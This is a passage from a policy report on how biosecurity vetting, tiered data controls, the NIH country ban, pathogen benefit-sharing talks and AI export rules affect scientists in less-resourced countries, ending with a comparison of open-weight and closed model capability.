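In a second experiment, with 8,288 decisions, the models chose among an undergraduate, a doctoral candidate, a postdoc and a tenured professor from the same country. GPT-4o picked the doctoral candidate in all but one decision, and Gemini did so more than 90 percent of the time. Claude usually preferred the doctoral candidate for articles and datasets but the professor for the CV. The models rarely chose the undergraduate, and when they did, the undergraduate was nearly always listed first. The prompts mentioned dissertation research but gave no purpose for the postdoc or professor, which may have helped the doctoral candidates.

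The experiment is only weak evidence about automated vetting. A host can approve any number of safe applicants, so it does not need to choose between two. None of the requests involved anything dangerous, and sympathy for a poorer country is a bad basis for a security decision. The prompts also left out institutions, so the experiment cannot show how a model would treat Anna's university compared with Mariam's. AlDahoul and colleagues note that newer versions of the models may behave differently.

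The results give developers reasons for caution. Small models are cheap and can run on a laptop, which suits a developer with little money, but they were the ones that favoured the Global North. In the pilot, the gatekeeper approved everyone, which would provide no security, although there was little reason to refuse a harmless request for an article. A developer could test a model before using it by submitting the same application under different countries, institutions and email addresses.

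Human reviewers may be no fairer. AlDahoul and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who emailed scientists to ask for data in the name of a fictional Pakistani doctoral student. The emails received significantly more replies when they placed the student at New York University than at the Lahore University of Management Sciences. The scientists were answering unexpected emails without set criteria, so trained reviewers might do better. Still, the result supports the worry that people treat affiliation with a famous institution as evidence of trustworthiness, and it weakens the case for relying on human judgment alone to make vetting fair.

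### CEPI's plan for users worldwide

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), the vaccine organisation that already has access to GPT-Rosalind, is developing its own AI platform. Carter and Olsen describe the system in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. It will plan and coordinate many steps of vaccine development, from tracking a pathogen to preparing documents for regulators. Its intended users include researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world. Carter, who co-wrote the NTI framework, advises CEPI on biosecurity.

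CEPI plans to sort the platform's data and tools into tiers by how much they could help someone cause harm, and to verify users more strictly for the higher tiers. The same access system will protect patients' genetic data, commercial secrets and data that countries share under international agreements. Users who need the full range of data and tools will have a close relationship with CEPI and its partners, backed by legal agreements. A scientist who has never worked with CEPI may therefore struggle to get access to the highest tier, even if the security checks are fair.

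CEPI wants to define clear, objective criteria in advance. In March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's Africa office held a workshop in Nairobi, where participants discussed how to decide which users and institutions to trust. They wanted these decisions to depend on context, and they wanted a representative, transparent and trusted body to oversee them.

These two aims can conflict. Fixed criteria protect applicants from a reviewer's prejudice, but a rule requiring every institution to have a biosafety committee would always exclude Mariam. A reviewer with discretion can accept other evidence, but can also reject her because her university is unfamiliar. CEPI could meet both aims by publishing acceptable alternatives for each requirement. The reviewer would then have to accept, for instance, evidence that a partner laboratory's committee will oversee Mariam's experiments.

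Export law may limit what CEPI can offer, however well it vets users. One case study in the NTI report describes an unnamed international vaccine organisation with plans very similar to CEPI's. The organisation expects that export controls may cover some of its databases or models, which would make them hard to share across borders.

CEPI has only just begun the technical work on the plan and is still developing the oversight system, so there are no approvals or refusals to examine. CEPI's intentions are more inclusive than those of most hosts, because a platform for global outbreaks would fail if scientists in the affected countries could not use it.

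### Possible remedies

A regional vetting body could solve Mariam's main problem under *Know Your Scientist*. Its staff would be more likely to know which small universities are genuine and who works there, and a host could assess one body instead of hundreds of universities. East and Central Africa already have institutions and networks that might do this vetting. Africa CDC, CEPI and PATH's *RPECA Nairobi Workshop Report* (2026) describes a regional research-preparedness programme launched with a workshop in December 2025, and mentions organisations such as the Rwanda Biomedical Centre and the Uganda Virus Research Institute. These institutions and networks would need money, staff and a mandate to vet users of AI tools.

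Those needs could be considerable. *Closing the implementation gap* proposes EU-wide rules for verifying people who buy synthetic DNA, with an advisory group to monitor biological risks across 27 countries. That group would need lasting funding and expertise in biosecurity, AI, cybersecurity and public health, which are scarce even in Europe. Poor countries would find it even harder to run their own national bodies. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* assumes that a country implementing it in full has publicly funded research institutions and access to a high-containment laboratory. It suggests that countries without them begin with basic governance and disease surveillance. Neighbouring countries could at least split the cost of vetting by sharing one body.

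A regional body would also need hosts to accept its decisions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no binding system exists for verifying who may use these models. An American developer could therefore ignore an approval from Nairobi. Funders could change this by paying for hosting only if developers recognise approved regional bodies. A regional body could also be a single point of failure, particularly if a government used it to punish a scientist who had criticised the government's handling of an outbreak. Scientists would need another route to approval or a way to appeal to someone outside the region.

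Vouching by peers is cheaper. Two or three established virologists could confirm that they know Mariam and her work, and the NTI framework already lets a reviewer count membership in a scientific group as evidence of affiliation. Peer vouching also resembles what happens informally now. A small foundation in the NTI case studies told Carter and Butchello that it saw no need for formal vetting because it mostly worked with people it already knew.

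That foundation's experience also shows that peer vouching works best for people with good connections. An equally good scientist who has not trained abroad or attended international conferences may know nobody whom the host would recognise. Dishonest applicants can also vouch for one another, so a host could require at least one referee whom it has already vetted. It could also limit the penalty for referees to losing their own access. That would be a much smaller risk than the one Feldman and colleagues want sponsors to take, so more people might agree to help.

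Feldman and colleagues suggest paid vetting for small firms. Applicants who lack recognition could then be vetted if they could afford the fee. This would help a start-up with investors, but it would help Mariam only if someone else paid.

Hosted computing is probably the most useful of these remedies, because it reduces the amount of vetting needed and helps laboratories that lack the powerful computers and technical skill to run a large biological model. A free download may be useless to them. Carter and Butchello argue that hosted access can therefore reach more people than open release, and they want funders to offer developers free or cheap hosting. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for training AI on sensitive biological data, in which governments pay for secure computing environments, check researchers' credentials and monitor what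 they do.

Hosting also has drawbacks for these scientists, who need a reliable internet connection, may have to upload unpublished data, and lose the tool if the host runs out of money or changes its terms. Interviewees told Carter and Butchello that shared platforms would be expensive to set up and maintain. Some thought scientists in other countries might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. Another warned that some researchers would not want to identify themselves, for fear that their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. An international organisation such as CEPI might be easier to trust, though its platform would serve only work related to epidemics.

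### Who gains from vetting

Some of the countries whose scientists would struggle most with vetting may also have the most to gain from it, because a pathogen designed with an AI tool could spread across borders and kill the most people where hospitals are weakest. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that gaps in health care and biosecurity make countries in the Global South particularly vulnerable to natural and man-made biological threats. Of 141 such countries it assessed, only 27 percent had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies covered biosecurity.

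The current Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had a natural cause, shows how much damage an outbreak can do in a poor country. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September. No licensed vaccine exists for Bundibugyo, the species of Ebola virus causing the epidemic.

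The counterargument is that the same vulnerability makes research tools more valuable in these countries. In the essay *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist who has worked on a Lassa fever vaccine accepts the need for safeguards but warns that they may weigh more heavily on people who study endemic diseases in resource-constrained countries. CEPI is already funding some of this research in Africa, including $3.9 million for three projects to strengthen outbreak modelling in Congo and Uganda. It is also giving the Egyptian company Minapharm up to $16.5 million to develop a Bundibugyo vaccine, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). If vetting meant to prevent a possible attack kept such groups from using the best tools, it could delay the response to an outbreak that is certain.

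The vulnerability argument is a good reason for some form of vetting, but it does not justify criteria that favour famous institutions. Malawi gains when a host turns away an attacker, but a host with little information cannot always tell an attacker from an honest Malawian virologist, whose exclusion would harm the country. A state could also set up a front institution that looks much like a small, unknown university. Better local knowledge would reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, which is the main reason to pay for regional reviewers. *Risky Business* itself urges governments in the Global South to press for strong rules where developers build the models, while making sure that those rules do not hinder health care and pandemic preparedness.

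Even a fair vetting process may not give scientists in less-resourced countries access to content about the pathogens that matter most to them. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends giving verified scientists access to some restricted content. But its categories also allow developers to withhold content about the most dangerous pathogens from those scientists. It refers to these pathogens as "select agents", the US government's term for pathogens under special control, which include the Lassa and Ebola viruses. An American virologist could study many other pathogens, but these two are local public health problems in parts of West and Central Africa, where a verified scientist could still be unable to use the tool for the work she was hired to do.

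Checking an unfamiliar university and calling referees may take weeks, which is tolerable for a three-year project but not during an epidemic. Hosts could avoid the delay by vetting laboratories in high-risk regions before an outbreak begins.

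## Restrictions on biological data

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer vet the people who retrain it, so some biosecurity researchers want to restrict the data needed to train a dangerous model. These restrictions would also affect virologists who never use AI, because they rely on the same data in their ordinary work. The restrictions would also relate to a long-standing grievance of poorer countries, which supply many samples of new pathogens but often get little of what others make from them.

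### Why restrict data instead of models

AI tools for biology will probably keep learning patterns from large datasets, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). A model trained without a certain kind of data should therefore be worse at tasks that depend on it. The workshop paper *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes three tests of this idea with viruses.

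ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, which predicts and designs genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). Evo 2 was then poor at predicting how well mutated human viruses function. Researchers later trained Evo 2, whose weights are public, further on human viruses. It got better at predicting human viral sequences that it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

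The third test is the main reason to control data. Evo 2's developers left viruses out of its training data to prevent misuse, but another team later restored some of the missing ability. If developers keep releasing weights, an attacker's remaining obstacle is the data. Computing power and programming skill are fairly easy to find, whereas new measurements of a dangerous virus require a laboratory, money and expertise.

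Each developer currently decides which data to exclude. Jassi Pannu, who helped write the main proposal for data controls, says developers have no expert guidance and have to guess (Iraola Iribarren, *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*).

Data controls might even help some less-resourced scientists. According to the workshop paper, developers have less reason to withhold a model if attackers cannot get the data they need to retrain it. Laboratories that depend on free model downloads could then keep their access, and the restrictions would mostly burden virologists.

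### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The workshop paper, which has many of the same authors, describes the levels in detail. Before the *Science* article was published, more than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering.

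| Level | Data it covers | How a scientist would get access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Freely |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or evade tests | Proof of identity and a physical security key |
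| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, and the closest monitoring, including facial recognition |

The upper levels are mostly functional data, which record the effects of genetic changes, such as how tightly an antibody still binds to a mutated virus. The paper ranks these data above plain sequences because scientists can learn little from a virus's genome alone about how easily it spreads.

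BDL-1 is broader than it looks because plants are eukaryotes, so it would include a new sequence of a virus that attacks cassava. Logging in and accepting a download limit is a mild burden, but it would fall on crop scientists and vets who pose no pandemic risk. The proposal describes its examples as preliminary and recommends that the final definitions be narrow.

The rules would apply only to newly created data. Laboratories would keep access to the sequences and measurements they already use, which matters most to those that cannot produce their own. Exempting existing data also limits the security benefit, since anyone could still train a model on decades of published viral genomes. The restrictions would affect both scientists and attackers more over time, particularly in work on fast-changing viruses, because old measurements of these viruses become less useful.

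Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would review that decision, and the board would handle the most worrying experiments itself or delegate them to some of its members.

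The operators of the secure computing environments would do most of the user screening, approving researchers and institutions under data access agreements. Scientists would send their code to the data and take away only results that had passed a check. They could not take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, so a laboratory that trained one would need the operator's continued permission to use it.

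Mariam, the hypothetical Lassa virologist, works at a university with no biosafety office. Her new Lassa sequences would be BDL-1 data, and measurements of how mutations help the virus evade antibodies would be at least BDL-3. If her country adopted the system, a regional committee could review her work, so her university would not need its own. Getting other people's data could be harder. The authors want every country with significant biological research to adopt similar rules, but they do not explain how a scientist outside the United States would apply for access to an American environment.

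### Burdens on researchers

The workshop paper bases its warnings on the experience of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research and already controls access to human genetic data. NIH committees can take months to decide on a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary or seem intended to block unpopular research, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The paper therefore proposes guaranteed deadlines, a neutral body to hear appeals, and rules clear enough that different committees would reach the same decision.

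They also want the rules to cover private companies. Some US biosafety rules apply only to institutions that take government grants, so a company that pays for its own research can avoid restrictions that a university must follow. Universal rules would remove that advantage. But if Congress is slow, they want NIH or similar agencies to start with their own rules, which might apply only to grant recipients.

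Secure environments are expensive because they need enough computing power to train AI models. The authors want Congress to pay to build a shared one that small laboratories could use. However, usage fees could help cover its running costs, and scientists would then have to pay for data they now often get for free.

Some of the proposed security methods seem badly suited to visitors and newcomers. Recognising users by how they type and move the cursor takes months of observation. Software that flags logins from unexpected countries might repeatedly block a postdoc who divides the year between Nairobi and London. The paper recommends many such tools but acknowledges that several do not yet work well, including watermarks that survive editing and hardware that hides data from the people analysing it.

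During a serious outbreak, policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, describes a tension between tiered controls and the need to share data quickly in an outbreak. An exemption helps only if officials grant it within days. The exemption also doesn't suit endemic diseases very well. Lassa fever returns to West Africa every year, and how freely Mariam could work would depend on whether it counts as a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak".

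The commentary's other criticism, of NTI's plan for vetting tool users, is that promotion committees took years to start rewarding scientists for open-source software, and most would give little credit for a tool released under managed access. The criticism applies to data too, and a scientist at a little-known university who hoped to build a reputation with a widely used open dataset would have the most to lose.

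The proposal's scientific basis could also weaken. The proposal assumes that models need functional data to learn the most dangerous abilities, yet the workshop paper acknowledges that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequence-only prediction keeps improving, the BDL-3 and BDL-4 restrictions would burden virologists without stopping an attacker. The paper calls for more experiments that train models with and without particular datasets. Under the proposal, the board would revise the levels regularly.

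### The NIH ban on institutions in six countries

The United States already uses a much cruder test to restrict another kind of biological data. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 2 April, barred institutions in six "countries of concern" from the agency's controlled-access databases, effective 4 April: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

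The ban covers 21 databases, including data on genetic variation, cancer cases and neurodegenerative diseases, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025). Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the databases also cover mental health, substance abuse and adolescent brain development, and mentions a cancer statistics database that scientists in China used heavily.

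These data describe people, so the security argument differs from the one for pathogen data. NIH cites an executive order and a Justice Department rule that aim to keep Americans' sensitive personal data from the six countries. In a later policy on blood and tissue samples, NIH says that the samples can reveal a person's genome and that NIH is accountable to the donors. Patients have a strong claim to that protection, and they cannot change their genomes after a leak.

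But NIH committees were already screening requests for human genetic data one by one. The ban overrides their judgment and excludes a cancer researcher in Havana regardless of the project or safeguards. Under the BDL proposal, access to pathogen data would instead depend on the user's identity and purpose. The NIH notice, as worded, restricts access by the institution's location rather than the scientist's nationality, unlike the June order on Anthropic's models. A Chinese postdoc at a Boston hospital could therefore keep access that an American working in Shanghai would lose.

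The ban disrupted research immediately. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was ending any remaining projects that involved the databases and researchers in the listed countries. According to the University of Marburg's report, the ban also halted projects elsewhere that included collaborators in those countries, so some scientists outside the six lost work too. In Yicai Global's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects*, specialists in genetics and cancer predicted that important international collaborations would suffer, though they spoke within days of the ban and had an interest in reversing it.

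The ban is mixed evidence about concentration. China has many rich universities, and a large Chinese institute may be able to recruit patients and build a substitute database, while a Cuban hospital probably cannot. But most of the world's poorest countries are not on the list, so whether the ban applies to scientists depends more on their country's relations with Washington than on its wealth.

NIH has also limited how approved users may use the data in generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing Security Measures NIH Controlled Access Data*. That limit applies in permitted countries too. A December 2025 notice (Federal Register, 2025) proposed revising NIH's main policy on genomic data to remove overlaps with its recent directives, including the country ban. The ban's inclusion suggests that NIH regards it as lasting.

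### The benefit-sharing argument

Access and benefit-sharing is the principle that a country which provides genetic material should receive a fair share of what others make from it. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. Poorer countries provide many of the world's pathogen samples and sequences.
2. AI models become more valuable by training on them.
3. The countries that provided them may then be unable to use the models or the data.

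If all three hold, gating excludes poorer countries from something they helped to build, as well as leaving them behind. Jim Thomas of the campaign group ETC Group makes a version of this argument about all kinds of genetic material. In *AI's Large Looting Models?*, he calls the collection of samples to train biological AI a new wave of "biopiracy".

According to a *Science* article on equity in pathogen genomic surveillance, outbreaks often begin in lower-income countries, where local health workers collect and sequence samples, and well-resourced institutions elsewhere turn the results into proprietary tests and treatments. Countries that get little in return may share less, as Indonesia did in 2006, which makes everyone less secure.

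The premise is much weaker for AI training data as a whole. Thomas himself says that most training sequences come from the Global North and from a few commercially valuable species. Functional data are probably the most lopsided, because they require expensive experiments. According to the notes for PodRocket's interview with Bloomfield and Pannu, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, most high-tier data originate in the United States. A Congolese clinic may well supply the sample that an American laboratory turns into thousands of measurements, but measured by data alone, the American contribution looks larger.

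The balance could shift as developers search for new material. Thomas describes Basecamp Research, a company that samples DNA in national parks and pays communities in the Global South to collect it. The company sells access to organised biological data, mostly from microbes. Its payments to communities are a form of benefit-sharing, whether or not they are fair.

For the second premise, the tests with ESM3 and Evo 2 are good evidence that viral data improve a model's performance on viruses. They do not measure how much any single country's sequences add, which is probably very little in a dataset of millions. Evo 2 is also a problem for the argument, because its developers deliberately left out human viruses and the released model therefore gained nothing from those sequences. Scientists in countries with frequent outbreaks got a free model that performs poorly on the viruses they most need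 to study. The workshop paper shows that a group with enough computing power can retrain the model on its own data.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the model. Anyone can download Evo 2, so no contributor has lost access to it. GPT-Rosalind and Mythos 5.1 at first went only to American organisations, but it is unclear how much pathogen sequences from poorer countries contributed to either model. The NIH ban is meant to protect data about Americans, so it is not an example either. The clearest future case would be a restricted database of pathogen measurements made from African laboratories' samples but closed to the scientists who supplied them.

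The argument is therefore strongest for a narrow group of products, such as a commercial model specialised in outbreak viruses, where contributors have a reasonable claim to access or some other return. That claim is based on fairness and does not remove the security objection to giving a particular person a dangerous tool. A host could address both concerns by counting a laboratory's contribution in its favour when it applies for access, while still checking its safeguards.

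### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex

Governments are negotiating rules on this exchange at the World Health Organization (WHO). Its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but postponed a central part, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex. Article 12 of the agreement requires countries to share dangerous pathogens and their sequences quickly and, "on an equal footing", to share the benefits fairly.

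The IGWG Bureau's *Draft PABS Annex* (2026), which the officers leading the talks produced in March, divides users into three groups.

| User | Main obligations in the March draft |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers of vaccines, treatments and tests | In a pandemic, offer WHO a target of 20% of production, with at least 10% donated and the rest at affordable prices; make annual payments; provide at least two other benefits, such as licences or training |
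| Other commercial users | Make annual payments and provide at least one other benefit |
| Non-commercial users | Involve scientists from the laboratories that supplied the pathogen, seek to make them co-authors, and consider other benefits |

The obligation on non-commercial users would do the most for working scientists in poorer countries, who would take part in the research as well as receive vaccines later.

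The March draft does not mention AI, but it could still apply to a company that trains a commercial model on covered sequences, since it applies to entities that use them "for commercial purposes". However, the draft does not define "use", so a company could argue that training does not count. The draft also allows participants to use the sequences only for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, a condition that would be hard to meet with a general model for designing proteins.

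A company that accepted these terms would still not have to let contributors use its model. It could pay its annual contribution and choose training or research cooperation from the list of other benefits. The draft covers biological material and genomic information, so it would also leave out most of the functional data in BDL-3 and BDL-4. Countries could receive benefits for a virus's genome but not for the measurements most useful to AI.

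In a February letter to WHO's members, civil society groups and academics said that the negotiators were neglecting biosecurity risks from AI and synthetic biology, and pointed to risks from access to sequence data. Third World Network, which reproduces the letter in *Biosecurity Issues In The PABS Negotiations* (2026), usually sides with developing countries in these talks, so concern about open pathogen data extends beyond rich governments and AI companies.

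Most of the dispute is about whether users must pay for what they receive. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) objects that the March draft binds countries to share but lets users choose whether to join. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts. According to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), the EU and other industrialised countries replied that full contracts from the earliest stage of research could slow it down, burden small companies and drive users to get pathogens elsewhere.

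Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks that tying benefits to data access is the wrong method, because users can often get the same pathogen from another source and tracking who used which sequence may be impractical. He would impose benefit-sharing obligations when a company seeks approval to sell a vaccine or drug, because governments have reliable power over the company then. This looks better suited to AI than tracking, since it is very hard to prove that a model learned from one country's sequence. However, contributors would get a share of the vaccine but no right to use the model that designed it.

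In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave the negotiators another year. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc that spoke on the opening day of the September round called for binding contracts. Many countries, mainly developed ones, wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan (2026) that his side could not accept any duty to share without contracts and early benefits (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

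The two-week round that ended on 13 November did not produce an agreed text, but it made considerable progress on both access and benefits, Brazil's ambassador said in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The countries now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

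For AI, the most important open question may be whether users can download the raw data. Buder describes two plans. The Africa Group wants the countries that provide pathogens to keep control of samples and raw data, with access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU prefers to connect existing databases under common rules, with several forms of access. An AI developer that could not download sequences would have to negotiate with the institutions holding them, which would give the countries that provided the pathogens some influence over the models. A virologist in Dhaka who wanted to compare Congolese sequences with her own might also have to negotiate.

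## Controls on model weights and the use of open-weight models

The case for restricting biological data is that nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights while their makers still held them, and of the chips used to train such models. It abandoned the rule in May, before exporters had to comply. The rule exempted open-weight models, so scientists denied access to restricted models could still download an open one. The best open-weight model is now about as capable as the best public model was three months ago.

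### The 2025 diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the largest closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published), to any other country. Exceptions depended on where the recipient was. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries with a cap on their chip imports.

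| Group | Examples | Advanced data-centre chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea | No licence if the buyer certified that it met certain conditions | No licence if the recipient took certain security measures |
| Middle group | Brazil, India, Kenya, Switzerland | No licence for small orders, and a national limit on larger ones | Licence normally refused, but allied companies operating there needed none |
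| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Cuba, Sudan | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

The groups did not simply follow wealth. The allies were all wealthy, but Switzerland and Singapore were in the middle group, and the most restricted group included some very poor countries as well as China. A university in Khartoum, which nobody feared would train a frontier model, was in the same group as one in Beijing.

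The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The bureau thought it pointless to control smaller models because copies were already in use around the world. For larger models, it planned to refuse nearly every licence outside the allied countries, because anyone who stole the weights could keep them permanently and copy them at no cost. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would have much reason to steal it. As open-weight models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones.

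This part of the rule would have had very little effect on scientists. AI companies do not give the weights of their best models to universities, even American ones. The bureau also placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a chemist in Accra could have kept using ChatGPT. The rule exempted foreign employees of companies based in the United States or an allied country from the deemed-export requirement for weights, whereas the June 2026 order against two Claude models covered every foreign national.

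The bureau gave several reasons for not controlling open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks "for now". It listed small independent groups that study AI safety among the beneficiaries, along with small companies that have expertise the big developers lack, such as makers of translation software.

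### What a university in the middle group could have bought

The chip limits look more threatening to science than the control on weights, but the small-order exception would have let a university in Nairobi, for example, buy up to 26.9 million points of "total processing performance" (TPP) a year without a licence to build its own AI computer. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* gives 21,000 TPP as the ceiling that the bureau later set for chips it might let China buy. The university could have bought about 1,280 chips with that TPP a year.

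One year's allowance of 1,280 chips was too small to train a frontier model. At 16-bit precision, the chips would have performed at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in total, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would have taken nearly two years at full speed, or nearly five at a more realistic 40 percent. But the university could have run any open-weight model of the time and trained it further on its own data. The rule did not restrict such further training up to at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken all the chips most of a year at 40 percent of full speed.

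Hardly any university in the middle group could have afforded that many chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would cost $32 million, excluding the building and electricity. A department that wanted one server with eight chips was held back by lack of money and unaffected by the limit.

The paperwork could have been a bigger obstacle. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, explains that the exception covered only direct sales, so a university could not use it to buy from a distributor. Universities in smaller markets often buy computers from a local reseller. The university in Nairobi would have had to find a manufacturer or foreign dealer willing to ship a single server to Kenya and handle the certificates, or wait for a licence. It could have avoided this by buying high-end gaming cards, because a separate exception covered advanced chips that were not designed or marketed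 for data centres. A few such cards can run a medium-sized open-weight model.

Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national limit of 790 million TPP, or about 37,600 chips, up to the end of 2027. The bureau could double the limit for a government that gave security assurances. Most national research computers would have fitted easily within the limit, but commercial data centres without special approval also counted towards it. Once the limit was reached, the bureau would have refused further licences, so a university that applied late with a large order could have been refused because a cloud company had used the remaining allowance.

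### Withdrawal and later chip rules

Exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and US allies had protested against the rule. Kirkland (2025), a law firm, warned that nobody knew when the replacement would come or whether it would be stricter than the rules in force before January.

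In January 2026 the bureau began considering individual applications to export chips below the 21,000 TPP ceiling to China, instead of refusing them. The conditions include independent testing in the United States, security procedures at the recipient, and proof that the sales would not cause shortages for American buyers (Federal Register, 2026).

The bureau formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on weights, only on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule that did so. The rule has two main parts that affect access to computing power.

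Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been using them remotely in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 570 chips, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. A Sudanese research group that rents four chips is far below this threshold, but the threshold appears to apply to all such customers of a data centre together, and a cautious operator might turn small ones away to avoid checking them.

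The second part requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips leaking from these countries to others. The risk comes from traders and data centres, but the requirement applies to universities too. Because the bureau has also removed several of the 2025 exceptions, a university in São Paulo may now need a licence for a single server that it could have bought without one under the diffusion rule. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian university could, and Brazilian scientists might end up renting from it. The bureau is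 accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and universities could ask for an exemption for small research orders.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models can cancel the effect of an access restriction only if they are good enough to replace the restricted model. One way to measure this is to take the best open-weight model's score and find how long ago a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for 3 December 2026, using an index of general ability. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model, at 368 points.

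Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of software tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of four months from the research group Epoch AI. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) reported that, as of June, the lag on one popular index was shrinking along a straight line that would reach zero on that date. He doubted this projection because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's figure of 93 days for 3 December 2026, though based on a different index, supports that doubt.

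When models improve quickly, open-weight models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lag lets closed models complete tasks 1.74 times as long as those open-weight models can complete. It reports that both can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. A scientist who wants to hand over a whole analysis might notice the difference, but one who wants help with a statistical script hardly would.

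There seems to be no published estimate of how far open-weight models lag on scientific research tasks, but a rough one is possible. Raschka's comparison matches each leading open-weight model with a version of Fable, and Anthropic has tested those versions on Terminal-Bench-Science.

| Public model | Release in 2026 | Score on scientific research tasks | Open-weight model with similar general ability |
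|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 24.7% | Amazon Ergo, released 1 December |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 52.6% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, released 4 November |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 74.6% | None yet |

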